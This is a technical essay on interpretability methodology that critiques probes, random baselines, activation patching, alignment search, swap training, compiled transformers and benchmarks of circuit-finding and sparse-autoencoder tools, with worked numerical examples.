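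To solve a control task, a probe has to identify each word from its activation and memorize that word's label. The network doesn't contain the random labels, but it does contain the words' identities, which are easier to read from some networks than from others.

This refutes the claim that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Hewitt and Liang had themselves relied on differences between representations. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which could explain the higher accuracy there. Selectivity is still a reasonable way to compare ordinary probes on the same activations, but it is harder to interpret across networks, especially when a designer has imposed the structure. Three reserved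 coordinates can hold much less about a text's exact words than 64 can, so a designer can raise selectivity just by making the reserved space small.

### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and found "active" spots in its brain, because they had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that methods for explaining neural networks produce similar false discoveries. They gave 300 film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights. Several principal components of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted whether a review was positive better than chance.

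Such a probe can work on a random network because the network still gives different words different activations. Words such as "awful" predict a bad review, and the probe can learn to recognize their activations.

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher makes B copies of the network with new random weights, applies the same method to each and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

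The trained BERT was compared with 20 copies that had random weights. On the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than the random copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer has to beat every copy to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold. Some of the layers that missed this threshold may therefore still encode more about sentiment than a random network does.

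Méloux and colleagues call correcting such errors a very low bar, and a structure imposed by a loss easily meets it. A random copy of Hoang's network would almost never match the trained one's near-perfect AUC. If none did, twenty copies would give p ≈ 0.048 and 999 would give p = 0.001. The smaller p-value would be stronger evidence that training produced the shells, which the designer already knew, but it would not be further evidence that the later layers use them.

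The baseline does catch structures that come from the architecture alone, because every random copy has them too.

### Current practice

Control tasks are still standard. Barez and colleagues list six standards for probing studies, starting with control-task baselines, and separately recommend comparing probes with ones trained on random representations. They also ask researchers to test causal relevance by other means, since a probe can't establish it. None of the six standards concerns whether the training loss put the structure in the network.

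In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) give a good recent example of a control designed for a particular confound. They had two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, solve problems from 25 tasks step by step. They copied the activation at each step into a run in which the same model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. A linear probe predicted these labels for new questions with an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

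Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting an activation's position and predicting the success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained two kinds of control probe. One predicted a random label fixed for each position. The other predicted the real labels after they were shuffled among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations and labels.

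The probes trained on shuffled labels had average AUCs of only 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen. Subtracting these from the AUCs of the probes trained on real labels gave selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263. These are differences in AUC, so they are not comparable with Hewitt and Liang's selectivities, which are in percentage points of accuracy. Selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task, but it was only 0.042 for Qwen on a task about judging causes.

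Position therefore can't explain most of the probes' success. Question difficulty might explain some of it. A probe could beat this control by recognising easy questions, on which many activations recover the answer, because shuffling labels across questions also breaks the link between labels and questions. Shuffling labels within each question would test for that.

These controls suit the study because nobody had trained the models to separate recovering activations from failed ones. If a designer had done so, the same selectivities would mainly show that the training had worked.

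### Controls on the imposing loss

Randomising the probe's labels or the network's weights leaves the shaping loss unchanged. To learn what that loss contributed, a designer has to change it and retrain the network.

The designer trains the same architecture on the same data without the loss term that imposes the structure. If the structure still appears, and untrained copies of the network with random weights lack it, it emerged from training on the task. Finding it is then much better evidence that the network uses it. If it doesn't appear, the loss term produced it in the original network. If the new network also does the task just as well, the task doesn't require the structure, though a network that has it might still use it.

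Hoang's first stage comes close to this control, because it built the sphere and helix into the architecture but trained the network only on the task. Country did not follow the planned arrangement, but a linear probe for it scored 0.9996 in the sphere version and 0.9997 in the helix version. With no training pressure beyond the task, the network made country readable along a straight direction, and the task did not require concentric shells.

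In the **shuffled-label control**, the shaping loss gets random labels while the task loss keeps the real ones. The random labels should again depend on a feature that recurs across texts, so that the network can apply them to new texts. For example, texts about France and Japan might go on the inner shell and texts about Brazil and Kenya on the outer one, while texts that mention no country are divided by their first word.

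If a probe finds these arbitrary shells as easily as the real ones, training with this loss can impose almost any division of the texts on the sphere. If the network also still recognises countries correctly, it must be getting the answer from something other than the distance, so the architecture allows it to bypass the sphere. The original network might not do this, but the designer could no longer assume that it doesn't. If the real shells form but the arbitrary ones don't, the earlier layers, which produce the sphere, can compute country more easily than an arbitrary division. This doesn't show whether any later layers use the sphere.

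The designer can keep the real labels but replace the sphere with an arbitrary shape that nobody has a theory about, much as Horn and Knapp rotated factors towards random targets. If the network forms that shape as cleanly and does the task as well, recovering the sphere gives no reason to think that spheres suit the network. If the arbitrary shape forms badly or makes the network worse at its task, the sphere has some advantage, but it may only be easier to train. Hoang's three-turn helix caused trouble that the one-turn version did not, perhaps because a tight coil is hard to learn and not because of anything about countries.

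Hoang's two final shapes, the sphere and the helix, amount to a small version of this control. At the third stage, the probe found both almost perfectly. If the sphere's score were evidence that the network computes with spheres, the helix's score would also be evidence that it computes with helices. It is unclear whether anyone has run the shuffled-label control or tried a wider range of arbitrary shapes, though both would take little compute on a network as small as Hoang's.

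## Causal interventions: testing whether the network uses the structure

Retraining a network with random labels or an arbitrary shape shows what the shaping loss can produce. To learn whether the later layers use the resulting structure, a researcher has to edit the finished network's activations while it runs and see how its output changes. Hoang did this with the sphere and helix, and the entrant who found the plane in BlueDot's puzzle network did the same in that network. Such edits give much better evidence of use than probes do, but they can mislead, and the most flexible edits would succeed on almost any network.

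### Four kinds of edit

Suppose a structure lies in a few directions of a layer's activation space. Let the columns of a matrix P be those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Then PPᵀh is the part of an activation h that lies in the structure's subspace.

Ablation erases whatever distinguishes one input from another in that subspace, usually by writing in the average:

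h → h − PPᵀ(h − h̄)

Here h̄ is the mean activation over many inputs. Hoang wrote in zeros instead, which is simpler but may give a value that the network never computes on its own. Replacement writes in a value of the researcher's choice, such as a point on the inner shell. Swapping copies the value from a run on another input, the donor, whose activation is h′:

h → h + PPᵀ(h′ − h)

The literature calls this activation patching or an interchange intervention.

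A researcher who doesn't know P can try to learn it with distributed alignment search, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The search starts from an algorithm that the network might be following. For example, the task might be to decide whether x₁ = x₂ has the same truth value as x₃ = x₄, and the algorithm might work out x₁ = x₂ first. If the network stores that first result in some subspace, swapping the activations in that subspace between two inputs should change the network's output exactly as swapping the first result changes the algorithm's output. The search rotates the activation space, swaps the first few rotated coordinates, and adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the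 share of swaps on new inputs after which the two outputs match. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind the method, in which an algorithm describes a network when matching edits to the two have matching effects.

| Edit | Prediction if later layers use the structure | Prediction if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The network gets worse at the feature, unless another route takes over | No change |
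| Replacement | The answer follows the value written in | No change |
| Swapping | The answer follows the donor's feature, and other answers stay the same | No change |
| Alignment search | The learned subspace also works on new inputs | No subspace works on new inputs |

Swapping two inputs with the same label is also useful. If two country texts exchange positions on a ring and the country answer changes, the later layers are responding to something other than what the designer intended.

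### Two results from 2021

Two groups showed that a language network may not use a property that can be read from its activations. Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which is ablation guided by a probe. They trained a linear classifier to read a property such as part of speech from BERT's activations, removed the directions the classifier used, and repeated this until no linear classifier could read the property. Then they measured how much worse BERT predicted words, and compared this with the effect of removing random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much BERT's word predictions depended on it.

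Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense could not help. Probes could still decode the property, partly because it was already in the ready-made word vectors the networks started from. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite both studies as evidence that a model may not compute with a concept that can be decoded from it. The second study also weakens the presumption that a structure nobody imposed must be there for a reason.

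### Arithmetic in three language models

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested on a much larger scale whether models use the structures that probes can read. They gave two-digit additions and multiplications to GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, and read the activations at the equals sign. They looked for 108 concepts, such as the units digit of the answer or the carry. Each combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing method counted as one cell, and every cell went through up to four stages:

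1. They averaged the activations for each value of the concept and kept the directions along which these averages differed more than they would by chance. Without preprocessing, 89 per cent of cells had at least one such direction.
2. They fitted six named shapes within those directions. A shape counted only if it made the data at least about 150 times more likely than a smooth curve with no repeating pattern did. The usual winner was a "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes steadily with the value.
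3. They removed the directions of related concepts and fitted the shapes again. If the evidence for the shape grew, the concept owned it. Otherwise they called the shape inherited.
4. They ablated and swapped the directions that the shape occupied, five at most, and subtracted the average effect of doing the same to five random subspaces of equal size.

A cell counted as causally active if ablation changed the model's raw score for the correct answer by at least 0.5 more than the random edits did. If the other scores stay the same, a fall of 0.5 cuts the odds of the correct answer by about 40 per cent. Among the 12 core concepts of written arithmetic, 154 of 337 cells (46 per cent) were active, all in the expected direction. Only 66 cells were active at a threshold of 1.0, so the proportion depends heavily on the threshold.

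Across the 1,330 cells that reached the later stages, owned and inherited shapes were causally active at almost the same rate, 41 and 42 per cent respectively. An edit can therefore change the answer even when the researcher has named the shape after the wrong concept. For example, the final 1 in 23 × 17 = 391 comes from 3 × 7 = 21, so directions that seem to encode "the answer ends in 1" may instead encode the product 21. Editing them would change the answer either way. Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed all four stages.

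The headline result on ownership, that 81 per cent of shapes are inherited, is partly circular. Two digits whose product ends in 1 must have a product of 1, 21 or 81, so the average activation for answers ending in 1 is a weighted average of the activations for those three products. Removing the directions for the products therefore removes the units digit too, whatever the model does with it. Kumar and colleagues say that an inherited verdict is expected here. None of the 217 cells for answer digits and carries were owned, probably mostly for this reason. Of the remaining 1,113 cells, 23 per cent were owned.

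The random subspaces are also a rather weak control. Each model's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so five random directions contain on average about 0.1 per cent of an activation's squared distance from the mean, and ablating them hardly changes the activation. The directions of a shape contain far more of that squared distance, because the first stage chose directions along which the activations differ. A stronger control would use directions with as much variation but no connection to the concept.

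Ablating the shape's five directions lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.6 for ablating the whole subspace from the first stage, which typically had nine directions. This is good evidence that the models depend on these five directions. It is weaker evidence that they use the ribbon, because erasing or swapping all five directions at once would have much the same effect however the points were arranged within them.

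### Moving along the curve

Researchers can test the curve itself by moving an activation along it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer at layer 28 of 32 and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for the same answers.

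If the seven days lay evenly on a circle of radius 1, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass within 0.22 of the centre, where no day lies, while the arc would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. When the researchers moved activations along the fitted curve, the model's probability shifted from each day to the next in order. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. For weekdays, the outputs' total deviation from the second curve over the whole path was 0.34 along the fitted curve and 0.93 along the line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the line was on average 2.8 times worse.

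They also worked backwards, choosing a path along the curve of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The search used no information about the shape of the activation curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the R² was only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

The forward test is easier to pass than it looks. The curve passes through the average activation for each of the seven days, and writing in Wednesday's average near the end of the network should give roughly the usual output for Wednesday even if the network doesn't use the circular arrangement. A chain of straight lines from day to day would pass through the same seven points, so the smooth curve would have to outperform that chain between the days to show that its shape matters. The backward test is better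 evidence because only the outputs guided the search, though the search was confined to 32 leading directions of the activations.

The same paper includes the simulated car from Goodfire's demonstration. Wurgaft and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the car's activation curve and distances along its behaviour curve. But they calculate the car's "behaviour" by giving each position a probability based on how close the activation is to that position's average activation. Both sets of distances come from the same numbers, so they were likely to agree. The predicted images, in which the car moves smoothly, are more convincing.

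### A swap that works along the wrong route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap in a subspace can have exactly the predicted effect even if the network doesn't normally use that subspace. Their smallest example takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second. The output is always x, which comes from the third value. The first value also contains x but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant because it is always zero, but changing it would change the output.

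Take x = 1 and swap in a value from a run with x = 5, along the diagonal of the first two values, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) in the first run and (5, 0, 5) in the donor run. Their positions along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, a difference of 4/√2. The swap therefore adds

(4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0)

and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, exactly as if the researcher had swapped the real route. Swapping the first value alone gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Swapping the second alone changes nothing, because it is zero in both runs. The diagonal takes the information about x from the first value and pushes it into the second.

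Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John are together and John gives something to someone, so the right answer is Mary. The model depends on which name came first. Makelov and colleagues used alignment search to find a direction for this in the hidden part of layer 8's feed-forward block (a small network inside the layer), which earlier work had found to contribute little. The hidden part has 3,072 coordinates but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions can't affect anything later.

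| What they swapped | Fall in the preference for the right name (%) |
|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 |
| The whole hidden part of the block | −8 |

Swapping the whole hidden part made the model slightly more confident in the right name, so the learned direction had its effect only when the rest of the block stayed as it was. By contrast, swapping along a direction learned in the residual stream, the running total that every block reads from and adds to, cut the preference for the right name by 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse it on average. The fall was still 127.5 per cent after removing the part of the direction that the relevant later components can't read.

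### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that this is not an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say that networks often spread information over many coordinates, and that alignment search had discovered something about how this network does so.

They also applied the test from the table's second row to the small network's real route. The output depends on the hidden values only through the direction (0, 2, 1), and the third value's direction has a component of (0, 0.4, 0.2) along it. Swapping along that component, again from 5 into 1, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the route that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

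The same calculation for the false diagonal gives 2.6, so the test ranks the false route above the real one. These figures assume the shortened direction keeps its reduced length. The original definition of a swap uses directions of length 1, and stretching the shortened direction to that length makes both routes give exactly 5, so the test rejects neither. Neither version of the test can tell the real route from the false one in this network. Makelov and colleagues say in a footnote that the distinction is artificial in the small example, because rotating the coordinates lets the diagonal take the role of the third value.

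For GPT-2, Wu and colleagues object that swapping the learned direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A careful researcher would not have announced such a direction as a discovery, but a modest effect can still mislead when several parts of a model contribute to one answer. Two other results favour the sceptics. The whole-block swap had no useful effect, and when Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random ones, they could still find a direction there, with an even stronger effect, so finding a direction with this method does not show what the block learned.

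Designers who reserve coordinates for a structure are less likely to have this problem, because they already know which coordinates to swap and don't have to search for a direction that gives the result they want.

### When any map is allowed

The search is much more likely to mislead when it can use curved maps as well as rotations. For example, a network might take two bits a and b and output 1 if they differ. Its last hidden layer has two values. The output is 1 when the first is positive, and the second has no effect on it.

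| a, b | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (−1, 1) | 0 |

By this layer the network has already compared the bits, but suppose someone claims that it still holds a and b separately and compares them later. To "swap a", the researcher uses this table to translate the hidden values into a pair of bits, changes a, and translates back. For example, setting a = 1 in the run with (0, 1) gives the pair (1, 1), whose hidden values are (−1, 1). The network then outputs 0, as does the claimed algorithm. Every possible swap succeeds even though the claim is false, because the comparison is built into the table.

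No single direction could do this. When a donor with a = 1 and a run with a = 0 have the same first value, the swap should flip the output, so it has to raise the first value if it is −1 and lower it if it is 1. But a swap along a fixed direction would shift the first value by the same amount in both cases.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under broad conditions, if a network solves a task, then for any algorithm that solves the same task, some map will fit the algorithm to the network perfectly. The proof assumes that the set of inputs is countable, that every input gives a different activation at each layer, that each layer can lead to every output, and that there are enough coordinates to lay out the algorithm's steps in order. For each combination of swapped values, the map only has to assign an activation that produces the required answer.

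The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned from examples. Sutter and colleagues showed that it can be on the task with the names. They trained curved maps, themselves small reversible neural networks, on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. The maps reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. An eight-layer map also fitted the algorithm to the largest model almost perfectly at every stage of training, although that model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

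High accuracy with an unrestricted map is therefore circular evidence that the network uses the algorithm. The test's designer imposed the structure on the map, and the network may have no designed structure. Limiting the search to rotations helps, and the accuracy of linear maps followed the largest model's skill fairly closely during training. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may learn part of the task. It is also unclear why a network should store everything in linear directions. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between a restricted map, which may miss structure that is there, and an unrestricted one, which can find any structure. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

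Testing on new sentences helps detect some of these maps. The curved maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. This check would not have caught the false direction in GPT-2, because Makelov and colleagues had already tested it with new names, objects and sentence patterns.

Wurgaft and colleagues suggest another restriction, editing only along curves fitted to activations that the network produces naturally. That would rule out many absurd maps, but it isn't enough by itself because every edit in the table of bits moves from one natural state to another. The map also has to be simple, or fixed before anyone sees whether the swaps work. An imposed sphere has an advantage here because its designer can state in advance that radius carries the class and direction carries nothing, then edit the radius alone. That edit is curved, but the designer doesn't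 have to fit anything to make it.

### Unnatural states and backup routes

An edit may put a network in a state that no input would produce, and the network's response may then reveal little about how it normally works. In the three-value example, the natural states all have the form (x, 0, x), but the false swap produced (3, 2, 1). Swapping the real route also gives an unnatural state, (1, 0, 5), which is even farther from the nearest natural state (2.83, compared with 2.45 for the false swap). Distance from natural activations is a reason for caution, but it doesn't reliably separate good edits from bad ones.

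Ablation can also make a used structure look unused. Makelov and colleagues mention earlier work in which later parts of a language model, normally inactive, took over when researchers ablated another part. Such a backup is harder to find than an ordinary second copy because it does nothing until the ablation.

Suppose a network sets a reserved coordinate to 1 for texts that mention a country and −1 for all others, and uses a second source of this information only when the coordinate is near 0. If half the texts mention a country, mean ablation sets the coordinate to its average, 0. The network then uses the second source, so accuracy stays the same and the researcher wrongly concludes that the coordinate is unused. For a text that mentions a country, swapping in the −1 from a text that doesn't would change the answer to "no country". When ablation has no effect but swapping does, a backup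 source is one likely explanation, and ablating both sources together would test for it.

### Which causal quantity a claim is about

In that example, changing the coordinate is sufficient to change the answer, but the coordinate isn't necessary for a correct one. "The network uses the coordinate" could be a causal claim about sufficiency or about necessity. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers should specify the quantity they want to measure before choosing an edit. A successful swap shows that an edit shifts the output on average over some set of inputs, but not that the edited part is the only route to that output, or that the network would have failed without it on a particular input.

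A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence. According to the study, readers can take verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims even when the method, such as a probe, has shown only a correlation.

An average effect, like Hoang's causal delta, can also be near zero because changes in opposite directions cancel. A test of whether the output depends on the coordinate at all should therefore look at the size of the change on each text. Claiming that the coordinate stands for "mentions a country" also requires predicting the direction of each change and counting how often the prediction is correct.

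## Networks trained or built to pass causal tests

In the fourth stage of Hoang's experiment, the loss rewarded the later layers for responding to edits of the sphere and helix, and the edits then worked. When a loss is designed to make a probe succeed, the probe's success is weak evidence that the network uses the structure, so the edits' success may be weak evidence too.

A successful probe doesn't show that a network uses what the probe finds, because training can make the probe succeed without making the network use that information. Training can make a swap succeed only by making the output depend on the swapped activations, so a successful swap is evidence that the network uses them, even if it was trained to pass the test. The same result can still be circular evidence for broader claims.

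### Interchange intervention training

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the swap test into a training method. The designer starts with a causal model, which is a small program or diagram stating which intermediate results lead to the answer. She assigns each intermediate result to some of the network's activations, and training repeats these steps:

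1. Pick a base input b and a donor input s.
2. Run the causal model on b, but give one intermediate result V the value it has for s.
3. Run the network on b, but copy in the activations r assigned to V from its run on s.
4. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to the causal model's.

The loss adds up the mismatches over many pairs of inputs:

swap loss = Σ L(C(b, V from s), N(b, r from s))

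Here C is the causal model, N is the network and L measures how far apart their outputs are. If the loss is zero for every pair, matching edits to the causal model and the network always have matching effects.

A tiny network shows why ordinary training may not be enough to pass a causal test. It should output "true" only when two inputs x and y are both true (1 for true, 0 for false). It computes h₁ = 0.45x + 0.05y and h₂ = 0.05x + 0.5y, and outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is always right. The causal model assigns x to h₁ and y to h₂. Under that model, copying h₁ from a run on (true, false) into a run on (false, true) should give "true", but the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false". It fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps. A single training step on one of the failed swaps fixed all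 six without changing any of the network's ordinary answers.

Geiger and colleagues also trained an image network on grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three the network should report. The training images never showed certain digits in certain places, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right. The designers assigned the digit in each corner to the matching quarter of an early layer.

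| Training | Correct answers, test images (%) | Successful swaps, training images (%) | Successful swaps, test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Swaps within and between quarters | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| Swaps within the same quarter only | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |
| Ordinary, with extra images made by exchanging digits | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |

Swaps between quarters probably helped because they put, for example, a 1 from the bottom left into the part of the layer reserved for the top right, where the later layers would otherwise never have received a 1.

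In another experiment, they trained BERT to judge how the meanings of two sentences are related. When they added examples made by exchanging phrases, BERT answered almost perfectly, but few swaps succeeded. With swap training, BERT answered almost perfectly and swaps almost always succeeded, provided the designers assigned the intermediate result to the sixth layer or later.

### Which claims a trained-in effect supports

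Replacing a network's reserved activations with those from another input tests whether its later layers use them. If they don't, the output stays the same, whatever the loss rewarded. Swap training makes a network likely to pass this test only by making its later layers use the activations, so the result isn't circular. By contrast, the shaping loss at Hoang's third stage made the probe almost certain to succeed even though the later layers still didn't use the shape.

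Success on the same swap is not evidence that ordinary training would have produced the structure, because the swap would succeed either way. Testing that claim requires networks trained without the swap loss, and the results for Geiger and colleagues' comparison networks differed between tasks. With the digits, 88.80 per cent of swaps on the training images succeeded after ordinary training alone, which they attribute to an architecture that keeps information from each part of an image in its own place. With BERT, a comparison network could do the task almost perfectly while failing most swaps. The swap-trained networks scored about 99 per cent or more in both cases, at least on the training images, so their scores alone could not have revealed this difference.

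A successful swap also does not show that the reserved activations are the only route to the answer. Suppose a causal model has two intermediate results, and the network stores each as a reserved value, with a spare copy of both in the other activations. The later layers use the reserved values unless both differ from their copies, in which case they use the copies. On ordinary inputs, the reserved values match their copies. If training swaps only one reserved value at a time, the later layers still use the reserved values, and the output changes as the causal model predicts. Every swap in training therefore succeeds, but replacing both spare copies can still change the output.

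Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found that this weakness matters in practice. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to contain specified circuits. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a computation. After ordinary swap training, components outside the circuit often still affected the answer. Their stricter version adds a penalty:

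strictness loss = Σ L(y, N(b, u from s))

Here u is a component outside the circuit and y is the correct answer for b. Swapping u should not change the answer, and the loss is high if it does. The main 16 networks passed every swap test in validation, both inside and outside the circuit.

### Withholding some of the interventions

Training on a test usually makes passing it weaker evidence. A learner who has practised only the examiner's route may pass a driving test but be unable to drive anywhere else. The pass still shows that the learner can drive that route, and the examiner can find out more by choosing another one.

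In the digit experiment, the network trained on swaps within the same quarter passed 99.47 per cent of swaps on the training images but only 16.88 per cent on the test images. It used the reserved activations on images like those in training, but the training result was not proof of a general mechanism.

Testing on new inputs is the weakest check. A designer can also withhold a type of edit from training. If she trained on swaps of one variable at a time, she can test by swapping two variables together, moving an activation part of the way towards the donor's, or ablating it. The network with spare copies would fail a double swap, because its later layers would revert to the copies when they found two disagreements. Hoang's swap test was also partly withheld, since the training had used ideal codes.

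Gupta and colleagues kept ablation out of training and used it as a test. When they replaced each component's activation with its average, only components in the circuit affected the answer. When they used zeros instead, some components outside the circuit also affected it. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

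A constant contribution would explain both results. Suppose a component outside the circuit outputs 5 for every input, and the later layers rely on that 5. Swapping in its output from another input, or its average output, leaves the 5 unchanged, but zeroing removes it. Mean ablation was therefore hardly a new test for such components, since strict training had already made the network robust to swaps, which have the same effect on them. The circuit may be the only part that passes on information about the input, as intended, but deleting everything else would still remove constants that the later layers need.

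The designer should decide in advance which edits a network with the claimed mechanism ought to pass, since such a network may still fail a very unnatural edit for other reasons. If she retrains the network until it passes a withheld edit, she needs a new withheld edit to test it.

### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. Programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. The compiler converts the program into a graph of steps and computes which values each variable can take. It then builds a block of weights for each step, assigns the blocks to layers and gives every variable its own directions in activation space.

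One such program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network has 14 coordinates at each position, and 12 of them hold the input. A feed-forward block uses another coordinate to record whether the current letter is "x". An attention layer, which moves information between positions, averages those values over the letters so far and writes the result into the remaining coordinate.

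Compiled networks look unlike trained ones because most of their weights are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing their coordinates, and the letter-counting network still worked with six. A sorting network stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, even though the loss had penalised differences between them. The compiled network had represented each number's destination with a separate coordinate for every possible position, while the compressed one apparently used a single coordinate whose size gave the position.

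The compiler's labels then no longer described the network exactly. A designer who uses a planted mechanism as an answer key has to check that it is still there, and good performance on the task isn't enough to show that. InterpBench uses compiled programs as causal models and trains new transformers to match them when internal values are swapped between inputs, which gives more natural weights and a direct check of the mechanism. InterpBench has grown to 86 networks.

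### Testing tools against a known answer

Once the designer has independent evidence that the mechanism exists, checking whether a tool finds it is a legitimate test of the tool, because a broken tool would probably miss it.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) reran several circuit-finding tools on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter. EAP estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and EAP-IG averages gradients along a path between two inputs. Edge-wise subnetwork probing learns which connections to keep to preserve the network's behaviour. The AUC in the table measures how well each tool ranks true connections above others. The next column gives the share of true connections each tool found when limited to the number of connections in the true circuit.

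| Tool | Median AUC | Median share of true connections found | Mean score for preserving behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.562 | 0.956 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.945 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.586 | 0.831 |
| Edge-wise subnetwork probing | 0.855 | 0.473 | 0.952 |

The best tools missed about two in five true connections despite an AUC of 0.98. Both figures can hold because true connections are rare. In a network with 262 connections, 15 of them in the circuit, a tool might rank nine true connections first, then 12 false ones, then the other six true ones. Only 72 of the 3,705 pairs of a true and a false connection would be in the wrong order, so the AUC would be 0.98. But the top 15 would contain only nine of the true connections, or 60 per cent.

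The last column also gives reason for caution, because subnetwork probing preserved behaviour better than EAP but found fewer of the true connections. In an ordinary language model the true connections are unknown, so a researcher would see only the behaviour score and might prefer the wrong tool.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested a score that measures how closely a network's output probabilities match the originals after a researcher replaces every signal outside a proposed circuit. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. The better circuit was the one that reproduced more of the network's own answers on fresh prompts when signals from other prompts replaced those outside the circuit. Among circuits that four automated tools had found in InterpBench networks, the worse circuit scored higher in 8.7 per cent of pairs when the replacement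 signals used in scoring came from other prompts, 12.0 per cent when they were averages and 28.9 per cent when they were zeros.

In one InterpBench network, under zero replacement, the score ranked deliberately altered circuits above the known one in 71.7 per cent of comparisons. In those comparisons, the altered circuits reproduced on average 61 percentage points fewer of the network's answers than the known circuit did. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the replacement signals, which change the conditions in which the circuit operates. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 ranking errors that they had selected for this test.

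Sparse autoencoders have done even worse when tested against known answers. These tools rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and researchers hope that each direction represents one feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations with 100 coordinates from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent, so good reconstruction was poor evidence that an autoencoder had found the right features.

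Imposed shapes are also useful for testing sparse autoencoders. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes a 2026 test with 48 planted shapes, including spheres and helices. The autoencoders captured the shapes' subspaces best at intermediate sparsity, though the researchers could still recover the shapes afterwards at other sparsity levels.

Tests in language models have also been discouraging. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than single neurons for locating a causal variable. Distributed alignment search did best, which is less surprising because it uses supervision.

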